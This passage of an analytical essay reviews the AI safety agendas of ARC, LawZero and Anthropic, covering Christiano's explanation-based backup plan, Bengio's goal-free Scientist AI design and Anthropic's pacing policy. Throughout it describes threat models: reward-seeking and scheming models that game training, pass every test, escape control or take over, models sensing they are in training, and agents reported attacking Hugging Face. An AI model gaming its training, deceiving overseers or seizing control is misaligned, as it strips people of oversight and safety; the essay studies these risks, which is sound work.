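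One of ARC's researchers, speaking only for himself, replied that the best case for the work did not depend on the full plan. He thought that if ARC could develop a formal framework for heuristic arguments and convincingly apply it to neural networks, the framework would very probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network would be. Matolcsi agreed that this would be exciting but thought ARC would still have to deal with unexplained facts about the world. After thinking it over, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was basically right about any realistic use in alignment. This concession weakens his reply considerably, because a framework that worked only for pure calculation might be valuable to mathematicians and still do little to make AI safer.

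In 2026 Christiano gave Matolcsi a bolder answer. ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational setting such as chess, including how much a queen is worth. It will take facts for granted only when they concern data from the outside world, and it will prefer simple ones, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". A statement that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so an estimator that prefers simple facts should not assume it. This answer is clearer than the one ARC had in 2025, but Christiano acknowledged that it makes the plan look much more ambitious. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on data from the real world.

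### Christiano's backup plan

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in mid-2026 and gave his reasons in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He thinks developers may end up with either of two dangerous kinds of model.

One kind seeks reward. Developers penalise bad behaviour when they catch it, which may teach a model to avoid penalties without teaching it to behave well. A powerful enough model could then escape human control to cheat without being penalised. Christiano thinks this would take no conceptual change from existing systems. He sees a model that would try to take over the US government as only a more capable version of one that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get reward.

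The other kind of model is a schemer, which has ambitious long-term goals and behaves perfectly in every test so that people will deploy it widely. Christiano considers schemers more worrying than reward-seekers, although schemers might look better aligned. If a model drifted into such goals during training, its good behaviour would earn more reward, and further training might make it more capable without correcting the goals.

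His probabilities for ARC's work are much less gloomy than this might suggest.

| Claim | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI | 20–30% |
| Every computational phenomenon has a good explanation | Very likely |
| People can find explanations of neural networks at a reasonable cost | Below 50% |
| ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time | About 10% |

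By "break down" he means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. So he thinks there is a 70–80% chance that existing methods could work all the way to broadly superhuman AI, though developers might still apply them too carelessly to prevent a takeover. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's. A commenter thought his estimate was far too optimistic, arguing that developers are already failing to align their current models and that most of what they call alignment is ordinary training with more rewards and penalties.

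Christiano is confident that explanations exist because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a calculation. He is much less confident that people can find explanations of neural networks, since this is possible only if explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain by hand what they discovered by hand, and Christiano hopes that researchers can likewise use gradient descent to explain the behaviours it produces. Even if explanations exist and people can find them, ARC must still handle real-world data and finish before AI makes its researchers obsolete. This helps explain why he puts the chance of success as low as 10%.

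He expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its present level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If nearly all of that reduction came from the 10% chance that the work succeeds, success would lower the risk by about four percentage points in that example. His claim that success would cut the risk "by a lot" might suggest a larger drop, but he is counting only what ARC's present work adds, and somebody might find the explanations later without it. He still thinks few other projects offer as much.

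Christiano used a chess program to explain to a commenter what success might look like. The estimator would give the program a lower chance of winning in games where it wasn't trying to win, because trying is part of what makes winning likely, but it would never report that the program had stopped trying. People could similarly estimate the chance that something would look terribly wrong if they investigated an AI's actions, and that estimate should jump when the AI begins a takeover. This wouldn't catch a takeover that no investigation could reveal. Christiano has ideas for dealing with that, but admits they are far from complete.

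### What ARC could give up

ARC has changed its methods several times since 2021, from training reporters to detecting anomalies, then to estimating rare outputs and matching random sampling. Throughout, it has held that training a model on its behaviour can't rule out that the model is gaming its training. Such training scores a model only on the cases developers can check, where a scheming model may do as well as an honest one, as with the two reporters in the vault example. Christiano repeated the argument in 2026 when he explained why ARC wants to penalise a model for how it would behave outside training.

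ARC developed each of its methods to get around this difficulty, so the difficulty is more likely to be ARC's core than any of the methods. ARC's choice after the 2024 experiment also suggests this. A group that only wanted accurate estimates would probably have concentrated on the search methods, which had done better in the experiment, but ARC preferred a method that doesn't depend on finding examples of bad behaviour. The choice is not conclusive, because ARC's staff may also enjoy this kind of mathematics.

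ARC's agenda belongs to the belt. Christiano calls it a backup plan, gives it about a 10% chance of fully succeeding, and thinks it makes sense for many other people to work on existing methods. As in Kitcher's example of the two methods, he can work on the approach less likely to succeed because he thinks too few people are working on it. He also spends one day a week at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Someone who knew only that he turned down other options to lead ARC might wrongly conclude that he expected existing methods to fail.

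Like ELK, the agenda makes sense only if powerful AI still resembles today's networks. Delays must also be too short for people to start from scratch once existing methods fail, and he thinks they would probably last months or years. Finally, developers must let ARC use its tools to monitor all of training. Winer points out that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a finished network's workings could be hidden this way, ARC would have to record the structure as it formed. Matolcsi worried that ARC would be too late to do this if a company built on a model it had already trained.

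The belief that explanations always exist is very hard to refute from within the agenda. Matolcsi's example is the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns certain square grids of +1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple reason why it should be. He wrote that ARC was therefore more or less committed to saying that either the conjecture is false or it has a simple explanation nobody has found. Lakatos's physicist reasoned similarly about the unseen planet. But ARC can abandon the agenda without deciding whether the belief is true, because explanations that are too hard to find would be no use to it.

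Christiano has said he is prepared to drop any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself. He also thinks that if the agenda fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6–12 months, a period that ends around the middle of 2027. This test is much shorter and more definite than any MIRI has proposed for its halt, though Christiano did not name a particular result that would count as failure.

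Even a clear failure of ARC's search would not refute Christiano's claim that behavioural training might produce a model that games the training. He has good reason to hold this claim, since it follows almost directly from how developers score their models. Many researchers who expect existing methods to work would agree with it, but they could still disagree with him about how often such gaming will happen. Experiments on real models can help settle that question.

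## LawZero and the case for AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio agrees with Christiano that developers who train a model on its behaviour may give it goals that nobody chose. ARC hopes to explain networks well enough to notice when this has happened. Bengio wants to change the training so that the model has no goals.

Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and his work helped create deep learning. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) recalls that he long played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He changed direction after ChatGPT came out. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, which had by then raised $30 million from donors, according to Fortune (2025). LawZero (2025) said in its launch statement that it was founded in response to evidence that leading AI models were starting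 to deceive people and protect themselves.

### Intelligence, goals and the means to act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case behind LawZero's work. It treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly it pursues goals, and what it is able to do, which the paper calls its affordances. Somebody with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but can't move, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. The danger comes from an AI with a great deal of all three. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes the plan as limiting goals and affordances while pursuing intelligence.

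Bengio and his co-authors think the usual training produces goals by accident. Developers first train a language model to imitate the writing of people who wanted to stay alive and sometimes lied to get their way. Developers then reward the model for answers that people approve of. This may teach it to flatter them or, once it is capable enough, to seize control of the reward. Bengio and his co-authors expect most goals to lead to a drive for self-preservation, much as Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2014. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio interpreted that year's incidents with AI agents the same way, because the agents had pursued goals that nobody had specified.

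MIRI would accept most of this, but it disagrees with Bengio about where goals come from. MIRI thinks an AI needs to pursue goals to finish long, difficult tasks, so AIs will develop goals as they become more capable. Bengio thinks goals come from imitation and reward, and that a system could understand the world very well without having any goals. In his November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he compared such a system to the laws of physics, which have no preference about what happens, so anyone who ran a very good simulation of them could trust the result.

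Bengio and colleagues argue mainly from precaution. They think that when an experiment could cause extreme harm and nobody knows how likely that harm is, people should hold off until they know the experiment is safe. They cite surveys in which many researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, but a high probability of extinction is not part of Bengio's stated core beliefs.

### Separating claims from facts

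*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the system, called the Scientist AI. Its central part is a predictor that takes a statement and some context and outputs the probability that the statement is true.

Much of what people write is false, so the developers first rewrite their data as statements that are certainly true. They enter measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said it, with the source and date. For example, the false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s² becomes the true statement that the Flat Earth Society published this claim in 2025.

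The predictor then has to explain these records. Whenever somebody has claimed X, a second component, the Explainer, must propose "X is true" as one possible reason, and the predictor must give that a probability. Suppose it initially gives a new pill a 1% chance of working. The company that sells the pill would praise it whether or not it worked, so its praise doesn't change that probability. A careful trial would report success 80% of the time if the pill worked and 5% of the time if it didn't. A successful trial therefore multiplies the odds by 16, which raises the probability to about 14%. A model trained to continue text would be influenced by how often people had written that the pill works, and the internet may hold many more advertisements than trials.

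The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follow from a fixed body of data and a starting assumption that favours simpler explanations. Bengio and his co-authors call an answer honest, even if it is wrong, when it depends only on the data and that assumption and not on the effects it might have.

They state what the rewriting must achieve but don't give a finished method. They also say LawZero should not start from an existing language model, which would have learned by imitation.

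### No reward for consequences

The second part of the design is a training rule called consequence invariance. It forbids rewarding, penalising or selecting a predictor because of what its answers would cause, even if they would cause a disaster. The predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, and its developers penalise it when it predicts them wrongly.

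The rule forbids some practices that sound harmless, such as rewarding a system for making few errors after its release. Bengio points out that the system could then do better by giving biased predictions that led its engineers to buy it more computing power. So developers cannot train it on the errors it makes in the world, or on errors it expects to make there. They cannot even choose between two saved versions by seeing which one worked better in use. But they can record what happened and include those records as ordinary data in a later training run.

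An organisation would find it hard to keep this rule for years. If one version of the predictor led to embarrassing results and the next did not, the staff would want to build on the second. They would then be selecting for consequences themselves.

Bengio and colleagues also give the rule a mathematical form. They consider swaps between possible futures that share the same past and that nobody could tell apart beforehand, such as switching heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training must treat a predictor and its swapped version alike. In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor could make the number settle at 5 by forecasting "up" whenever it was below 5 and "down" whenever it was above. But up and down are mirror images here, so a predictor that obeys the symmetry must push the number towards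 −5 exactly as hard as towards 5, and can't make it settle at either.

Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that the same predictor could still drive the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The symmetry rules out goals that favor one equivalent future over another, so the protection it gives depends on how many such symmetries the real world has.

### The code around the predictor

The predictor only produces probabilities. Separate code, which people can read and audit, carries out any searches or other actions and decides which answers to release. Before releasing an answer, the code gets the predictor's estimates of the chance of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it isn't. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 with the answer and 1 in 10,000 without it, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about ten. The code withholds any answer that would raise the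 odds by more than a set amount.

Limiting the risk added by each answer doesn't limit the total risk. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of harm by 1%, together they would multiply the odds by about 21,000. Bengio and his co-authors must therefore also assume that a perfectly honest predictor behind this filter would be safe over the whole period of use.

People must also specify what counts as harm. The paper acknowledges that a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve alignment on its own. It argues that its own definition can be imperfect, because the filter uses it only to decide what to withhold, and the predictor doesn't pursue it as a goal.

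### The theorem

A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, even behind the filter, would raise the odds of the chosen harm by more than people have decided to accept. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are sorted into narrow bands by their score on the training objective, R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R is 10⁻²⁰ and C is a million, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 10⁻¹⁴. If C is instead 10²⁰, the bound is 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

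The proof takes a few lines of algebra, assuming C has a limit. Nobody can yet compute either number, so the safety case depends on the reasons for thinking both are small.

Bengio and colleagues think R is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users badly, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and they offer the figure only to give a sense of scale, but the fraction could be far larger if the errors have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly classified flattery as harmless might approve all 10,000 replies because of that one mistake.

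| What produces the 10,000 errors | Separate mistakes needed | Fraction of predictors, at 1% for each mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A different mistake for every reply | 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| A different mistake for every user | 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| One mistake about flattery | 1 | 10⁻² |

They accept that a systematic mistake of this kind would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because it would contradict much of the other evidence in the data, and training penalises such contradictions. This reasoning is plausible for flattery, which people have written about for centuries, but less so for kinds of harm that nobody has described yet.

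The argument about C is more important, because training regularly produces behavior that would almost never arise by chance. In his talk, Bengio estimated that someone playing Go at random would have about a 1 in 100 chance of finding a good move each turn, and so about a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of playing a whole game well. AlphaGo Zero still learned to play well, because its training rewarded winning. So the rarity of dangerous predictors protects people only if nothing in training leads towards them, which consequence invariance is meant to ensure.

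A network could conceivably learn to predict well by developing a dangerous agent inside itself that plans how to predict. Training would then favour the agent because it predicts well. Bengio and his co-authors answer that such an agent would either show up in the Explainer's written reasons or have to make many errors about harm, which training penalises. They concede that a network may contain beliefs that never appear in the written reasons.

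They offer a fallback argument for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior, so it should end up as safe as a perfectly honest predictor. This argument doesn't depend on C, but it leaves open whether training produces dangerous predictors before reaching that point, and developers always stop training before then.

### Accuracy and safety

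*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) concludes that accuracy and safety do not trade off, because both depend on the same target. A predictor that hides a danger is giving a wrong probability, so training that makes it more accurate also makes it less deceptive. More computing power should also help. In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors argued that ordinary AI agents, by contrast, tend to become more prone to deception as developers use more computing power on them.

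The theorem applies only to hidden goals in the predictor itself. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, and an accurate answer about how to make a weapon is more dangerous in the wrong hands than an inaccurate one. It also doesn't cover errors caused by a lack of data, groups of predictors that interact, or agents that people build on top of a predictor.

### Proposed tests

Bengio and colleagues propose several experiments on the design but report none. Researchers could ask the predictor about the same claim as a fact and as something somebody said, and check that it distinguishes the two. They could also check that it gives the same answer when they paraphrase or translate a question, and that it doesn't assign high probabilities to two contradictory statements.

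They also suggest a way to refute the claim that R is small. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim, but it might still be false if they found none, because they could have missed some. Researchers could also check whether anything the training algorithm responds to, such as the direction of its own adjustments, predicts which networks are dangerous. If so, C might be large.

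LawZero's researchers have also experimented on existing language models. They report that several models could detect when somebody had disturbed their internal activity and pick out the affected sentence, often perfectly. Developers sometimes disturb a network in this way during training, so a model might be able to detect from its internal activity that it is in training. This is another reason to distrust tests of ordinary models, but the experiments didn't test the Scientist AI.

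### Withholding without lying

Bengio has said that the Scientist AI might withhold something it knows but would not lie. In his talk, he treated the predictor as sorting statements into true, false and unknown. He argued that, with enough data and computing, the worst it can do is answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth, so people can believe it when it confidently calls a statement true.

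Questions about future harm don't fit this scheme directly, because nobody can be certain what will happen. Bengio proposes asking about the probability of harm instead. Even if it is uncertain whether an accident will happen, the data and the starting assumption determine whether its probability is between 0.90 and 0.95, and a powerful enough system could work that out.

ARC wanted more than this, since a solution to ELK would have to reveal whatever information the predictor has about the diamond in the vault. A reporter that answered "unknown" to every difficult question would have failed. Bengio needs only the confident answers to be right, because the system's owner rejects any plan that the system can't confirm is safe. But a system that answered "unknown" too often would be of little use, even though it would be safe.

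It is less clear that Bengio avoids the problem ARC found with confident answers. One of ARC's two reporters confidently answers that the diamond is safe, because a person watching the screen would believe so. Bengio's separation of claims from facts is supposed to prevent this, since "people would say the diamond is there" and "the diamond is there" are different statements. But the second statement has to keep its ordinary meaning in cases that nobody can check. For this, he relies on the way words keep their meaning in new sentences, and on the many measurements, paraphrases and contradictions that the meaning has to fit. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, he named this one. He said the meaning of a statement might drift during training, and though he had arguments that it shouldn't, he couldn't completely rule it out.

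The promise also covers only most questions. Suppose the predictor rates one in a million harmful plans as safe with high confidence. An agent that submitted ten million harmful plans would get about ten approved. Bengio has acknowledged that an agent might exploit the guardrail's mistakes, and said he has plans for designing agents that don't.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can affect the event it predicts, even if the forecaster doesn't care what happens. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing. If the Scientist AI published a figure above 50%, customers would rush to withdraw their money and the chance would rise to 90%. A forecast of 5% would therefore be correct if published, and so would a forecast of 90%.

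Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating publication as an action. The predictor estimates what would happen if each figure were published, and no reward depends on what happens after publication. The separate code then looks for figures that would still be correct once people had read them. If there are several, it can choose the least harmful. In this example, it would publish 5%.

Sometimes any forecast would be wrong once published. This would happen if a forecast above 50% led the government to rescue the bank, cutting its chance of failure to 10%, while any lower forecast left that chance at 80%. The code could publish the closest figure, just under 50% and about 30 points too low, or publish nothing. Either option is a choice about the world, made in code that people can inspect. Using such code seems a reasonable answer to the fear of hidden steering, but it gives a good deal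 of power to whoever writes it.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues described in 2025 how someone could build a system with goals mostly from a system without them. A user asks the Scientist AI what to do next to achieve some goal, does it, reports what happened and asks again. The user and the predictor together make an agent, although the predictor still has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues proposed to prevent this kind of misuse with technical guardrails, security and laws.

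In 2026 they added that an agent built this way has its goal written in code that an auditor can read, which is an advantage over a goal hidden in billions of numbers. It doesn't help if the goal is bad or badly specified. Bengio writes in his 2025 paper that it appears impossible to define the difference between right and wrong without going through every case. He proposes that people decide democratically which actions are off limits, and that the predictor estimate whether an action breaks those rules under any reasonable interpretation.

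Critics also doubt that anyone would choose a predictor when companies can sell agents. Bengio has said that companies invest in agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck" (Fortune, 2026). He responds that much of what people want from AI, such as new medicines, depends more on good hypotheses and well-designed experiments than on agents. He also argues that countries would find it easier to agree to restrict dangerous agents if they could get most of the benefits without them.

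Wiblin interviewed Bengio in April 2026 for *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*. He writes that Bengio had extended the design and now believed the honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. Bengio also thought it need not cost more than existing systems. Wiblin adds that critics expect the method to be less solid in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter.

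The paper that followed in July doesn't settle this, because it leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work. The guarantees would be harder to maintain for an agent than for a question-answering system, since an agent would repeatedly consult the predictor about plans selected for their likely success.

### Whether the core was ever "no agents"

LawZero introduced the Scientist AI to the public as "non-agentic", and a year later it described agents as the direction of its current research. Bengio had planned for agents from the beginning, so the change did not mean that LawZero had given up its central idea. The February 2025 paper already proposed using the Scientist AI to help build superintelligence more safely, and urged people either not to build superintelligent agents or to make them "safe by design before building them". In his April talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks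 & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) presented AI without agency as a possible path towards safe agents. By November he was calling it a building block for them.

All of these statements fit the belief that AI should have no goals acquired by accident. Under that belief, an agent is acceptable if people chose its goal and can read it, and if an honest predictor checks its actions. A group whose core belief was that no one should build agents would be unlikely to propose, from the start, using its main invention to build them. Non-agentic AI was the first stage of the plan and a good way to explain it.

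Bengio and his co-authors kept the ban on training the predictor by consequences when they moved towards agents, and they apply it even to tools. If a component learns which searches to run, its developers may reward it for making predictions more accurate, but not for its effects on the world. They write that their theorem would not cover a predictor that was itself trained on the results of its actions.

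LawZero's work makes sense only if an AI can be highly intelligent without having goals. If MIRI is right that highly capable systems will have goals, a predictor able to outthink a superintelligent agent would be dangerous in the same way, and changing the training would not help. LawZero must also believe that it has enough time to finish the work, and that companies or governments would use the result. It doesn't need to believe that catastrophe is likely, or that current methods are sure to fail.

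### What LawZero turns down

LawZero forbids its predictor to learn from results, although this is among the most effective ways to improve an AI product. Starting with an existing language model would also be much cheaper than training a new system on rewritten data. Bengio and colleagues would accept that shortcut in experiments that compare the two approaches, but not for the Scientist AI itself. A group that mainly wanted an impressive product, or one that feared only careless companies, would have little reason to accept these restrictions. One would expect them from people who think the danger starts with imitation and reward, so they are the best evidence for LawZero's revealed core.

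LawZero has been less strict about money. It became a non-profit to protect itself from both market and government pressure. In October 2026, Bengio announced that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work, and that he had a plan to secure billions more. He stressed that LawZero answers to no shareholders. The governments may have less reason than shareholders to demand a product quickly, but they will have their own expectations.

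Bengio and his co-authors have said which results would count against parts of their safety case, but not which would make them abandon the approach. If a predictor trained by their rules still steered its users towards some outcome, that would directly threaten the core of that case. They could reply that the training data had been rewritten badly or that there was too little of it, and at first they might be right.

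### Bengio's policies

Bengio campaigns for limits on AI and is also trying to build a safer kind. In October 2025, Bengio (2025) drew attention to a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it. He asked for strong technical guardrails and for the public to have "a much stronger say". In September 2026, he said humanity was losing control of AI and needed safeguards like those on nuclear arms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). Soon afterwards, he briefed the UN Security Council on the year's incidents.

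Almost anyone who thought the danger serious could support these measures, so they are weak evidence of which danger he has in mind. He wants restraint but is also trying to build very capable AI himself, which is more informative. He evidently thinks people working today can find a safe method, and in his October essay he wrote that he had never been more confident.

He addressed that essay to researchers he had trained or who had learned from his work. He told them that if they put safety first, they should leave the leading AI companies. He granted that there are good reasons to stay, since employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their aim of releasing the next model. He rejected the arguments that America must reach self-improving AI before China and that each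 company must do so before less responsible rivals.

The request fits the belief that the training method is at fault, because on that view even careful people who train AI by imitation and reward would give it accidental goals. But Bengio didn't make that argument in the essay. He wrote about incentives, and someone who thought current methods would work if developers took their time could have written much the same. LawZero also needs staff, and he told his readers that it lacked "time, and people like you". The essay is therefore better evidence of his distrust of the companies than of his theory of AI.

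He also wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". LawZero can't be following that rule, because its theorem shows only that the probability of a dangerous predictor is small, and people must still decide how much added risk to accept. He may have meant that no company has the right to accept such a risk on everyone's behalf.

In the same essay Bengio doubted that governments would regulate AI in time. If they don't, and companies don't stop on their own, his confidence depends on LawZero finishing a system that companies will want to use before one of them loses control of AI much more capable than the agents of 2026. He gave no date for that.

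## Those who warn of AI and build it

When Bengio urged researchers to leave the leading AI companies, many of them already shared his fears. They make AI more capable for a living, even though they say it could kill everyone.

Anthropic is the main example. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). It now has more than 5,000 employees. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, it warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

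Companies have to tell investors about serious risks, so a prospectus is weak evidence of what anyone believes. Anthropic's leaders have explained their reasons much more fully elsewhere.

### The argument for building it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do, and that they can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

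Amodei argues that powerful AI will arrive whether or not Anthropic takes part, because many companies and countries can build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

Frontier developers can also study the systems most relevant to AI risk. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive people much or act coherently in the world. Slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

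Amodei also thinks a careful company can improve its rivals, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Anthropic can also publish its safety methods for others to use, and argue for better laws.

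This removes the simplest charge of contradiction. Somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 15% can reasonably work at Anthropic if he thinks it would be 17% without the company. But nobody can check the 17%, because we can't observe a world without Anthropic. Amodei says the company's record supports its strategy. His example of the recruits shows how rivals come to copy good practices. But he admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field, and the example doesn't show that the benefit outweighs that harm.

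In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, points out that by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. He also thinks that even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate, so getting every other company to match them isn't worth a faster race to superintelligence.

### Giving up the promise to pause

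In 2023 Anthropic pledged never to train an AI system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped this pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made little sense for Anthropic to bind only itself "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Anthropic promised instead to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

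According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new policy still commits Anthropic to some measures whatever other developers do. Other measures, including some that Anthropic used to present as its own commitments, are now listed only as recommendations for the whole industry. One recommendation is that developers of sufficiently capable models give a strong argument that they are not making a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations.

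Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for, as Shapero reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026). Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its safety policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

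Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute read the change differently. She said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests and showing customers that it was open for business.

Even if Anthropic's explanation is right, the change is evidence against the Race to the Top. Anthropic had set an example by promising to stop, the practice that would matter most in an emergency, but its rivals had not followed it far enough for Anthropic to keep the promise. Rivals may be less willing to copy a promise that could make them lose the race than practices that help them recruit.

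### A resignation and a reply

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out Coxon's argument. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

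Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company cited its tests for dangerous abilities and its policy, which it had loosened in February.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that people there really believed AI could kill all humans. He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that it still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, and that it was unclear whether it was on course to have one.

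Hubinger's reply is good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence about the people who decide what Anthropic builds. Some critics think that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. That might explain a warning that AI is dangerous, but it hardly explains why a senior employee would say, two months before the company sold its shares, that Anthropic had no plan for the danger.

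Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, so he probably means what he says too. He and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger but disagree about whether someone who sees it should stay.

### Slower, but not stopped

A few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. He said AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6–12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company, democratic countries to limit the pace of progress together, and the United States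 to seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could advance. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would begin with a 14-day wait. The company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

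In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Dewi Gould and J Bostock used an existing model of how AI might speed up its own development. They calculated that such a wait would delay superintelligence by about four months if it lasted 60 days, and by 37 days if it lasted 14. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two". If the delay kept growing at the same rate, companies would have to wait about six months after each model to gain one year. However, the waiting period is only one part of the law Amodei proposes.

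Olle Häggström thinks a longer wait would not be enough either. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks they should stop the car, and that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85.

### What Anthropic holds fixed

Anthropic loosened its own rules in February, and in September its chief executive began asking for stricter rules for everyone. The company kept building frontier models throughout. Both changes fit a belief that no company can stop AI by refusing to build it.

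That belief doesn't explain why Anthropic builds AI, because MIRI believes something very similar and campaigns for a worldwide halt instead. Anthropic must also believe that a careful developer makes AI safer by enough to outweigh the danger of speeding up its development. This second belief is a better candidate for Anthropic's core belief, and it doesn't require anyone there to think the risk is low.

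Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He opposes one partly because he expects great benefits from AI and believes people can build it safely. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't build AI only because nobody could stop it, since it should then welcome any pause that became feasible. Anthropic has sometimes sounded more open to the idea. According to Semafor, one of its co-founders wrote in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause.

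Anthropic has also turned down business. The Next Web noted that the Pentagon signed deals with competitors that accepted fewer restrictions. This suggests Anthropic will give up money for some principles, but restrictions on how a customer uses AI have little to do with whether anyone should build it.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is consistent with his argument, because Anthropic's care would then achieve nothing and its work would only speed up AI development. But he names no result that would convince the company of this. Hubinger's admission doesn't meet the condition, since a company can lack a plan for years and still think that one is possible. Anthropic was much more definite in its 2023 pledge about what would make it stop, but it later withdrew the pledge.

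### Two companies that would act alike

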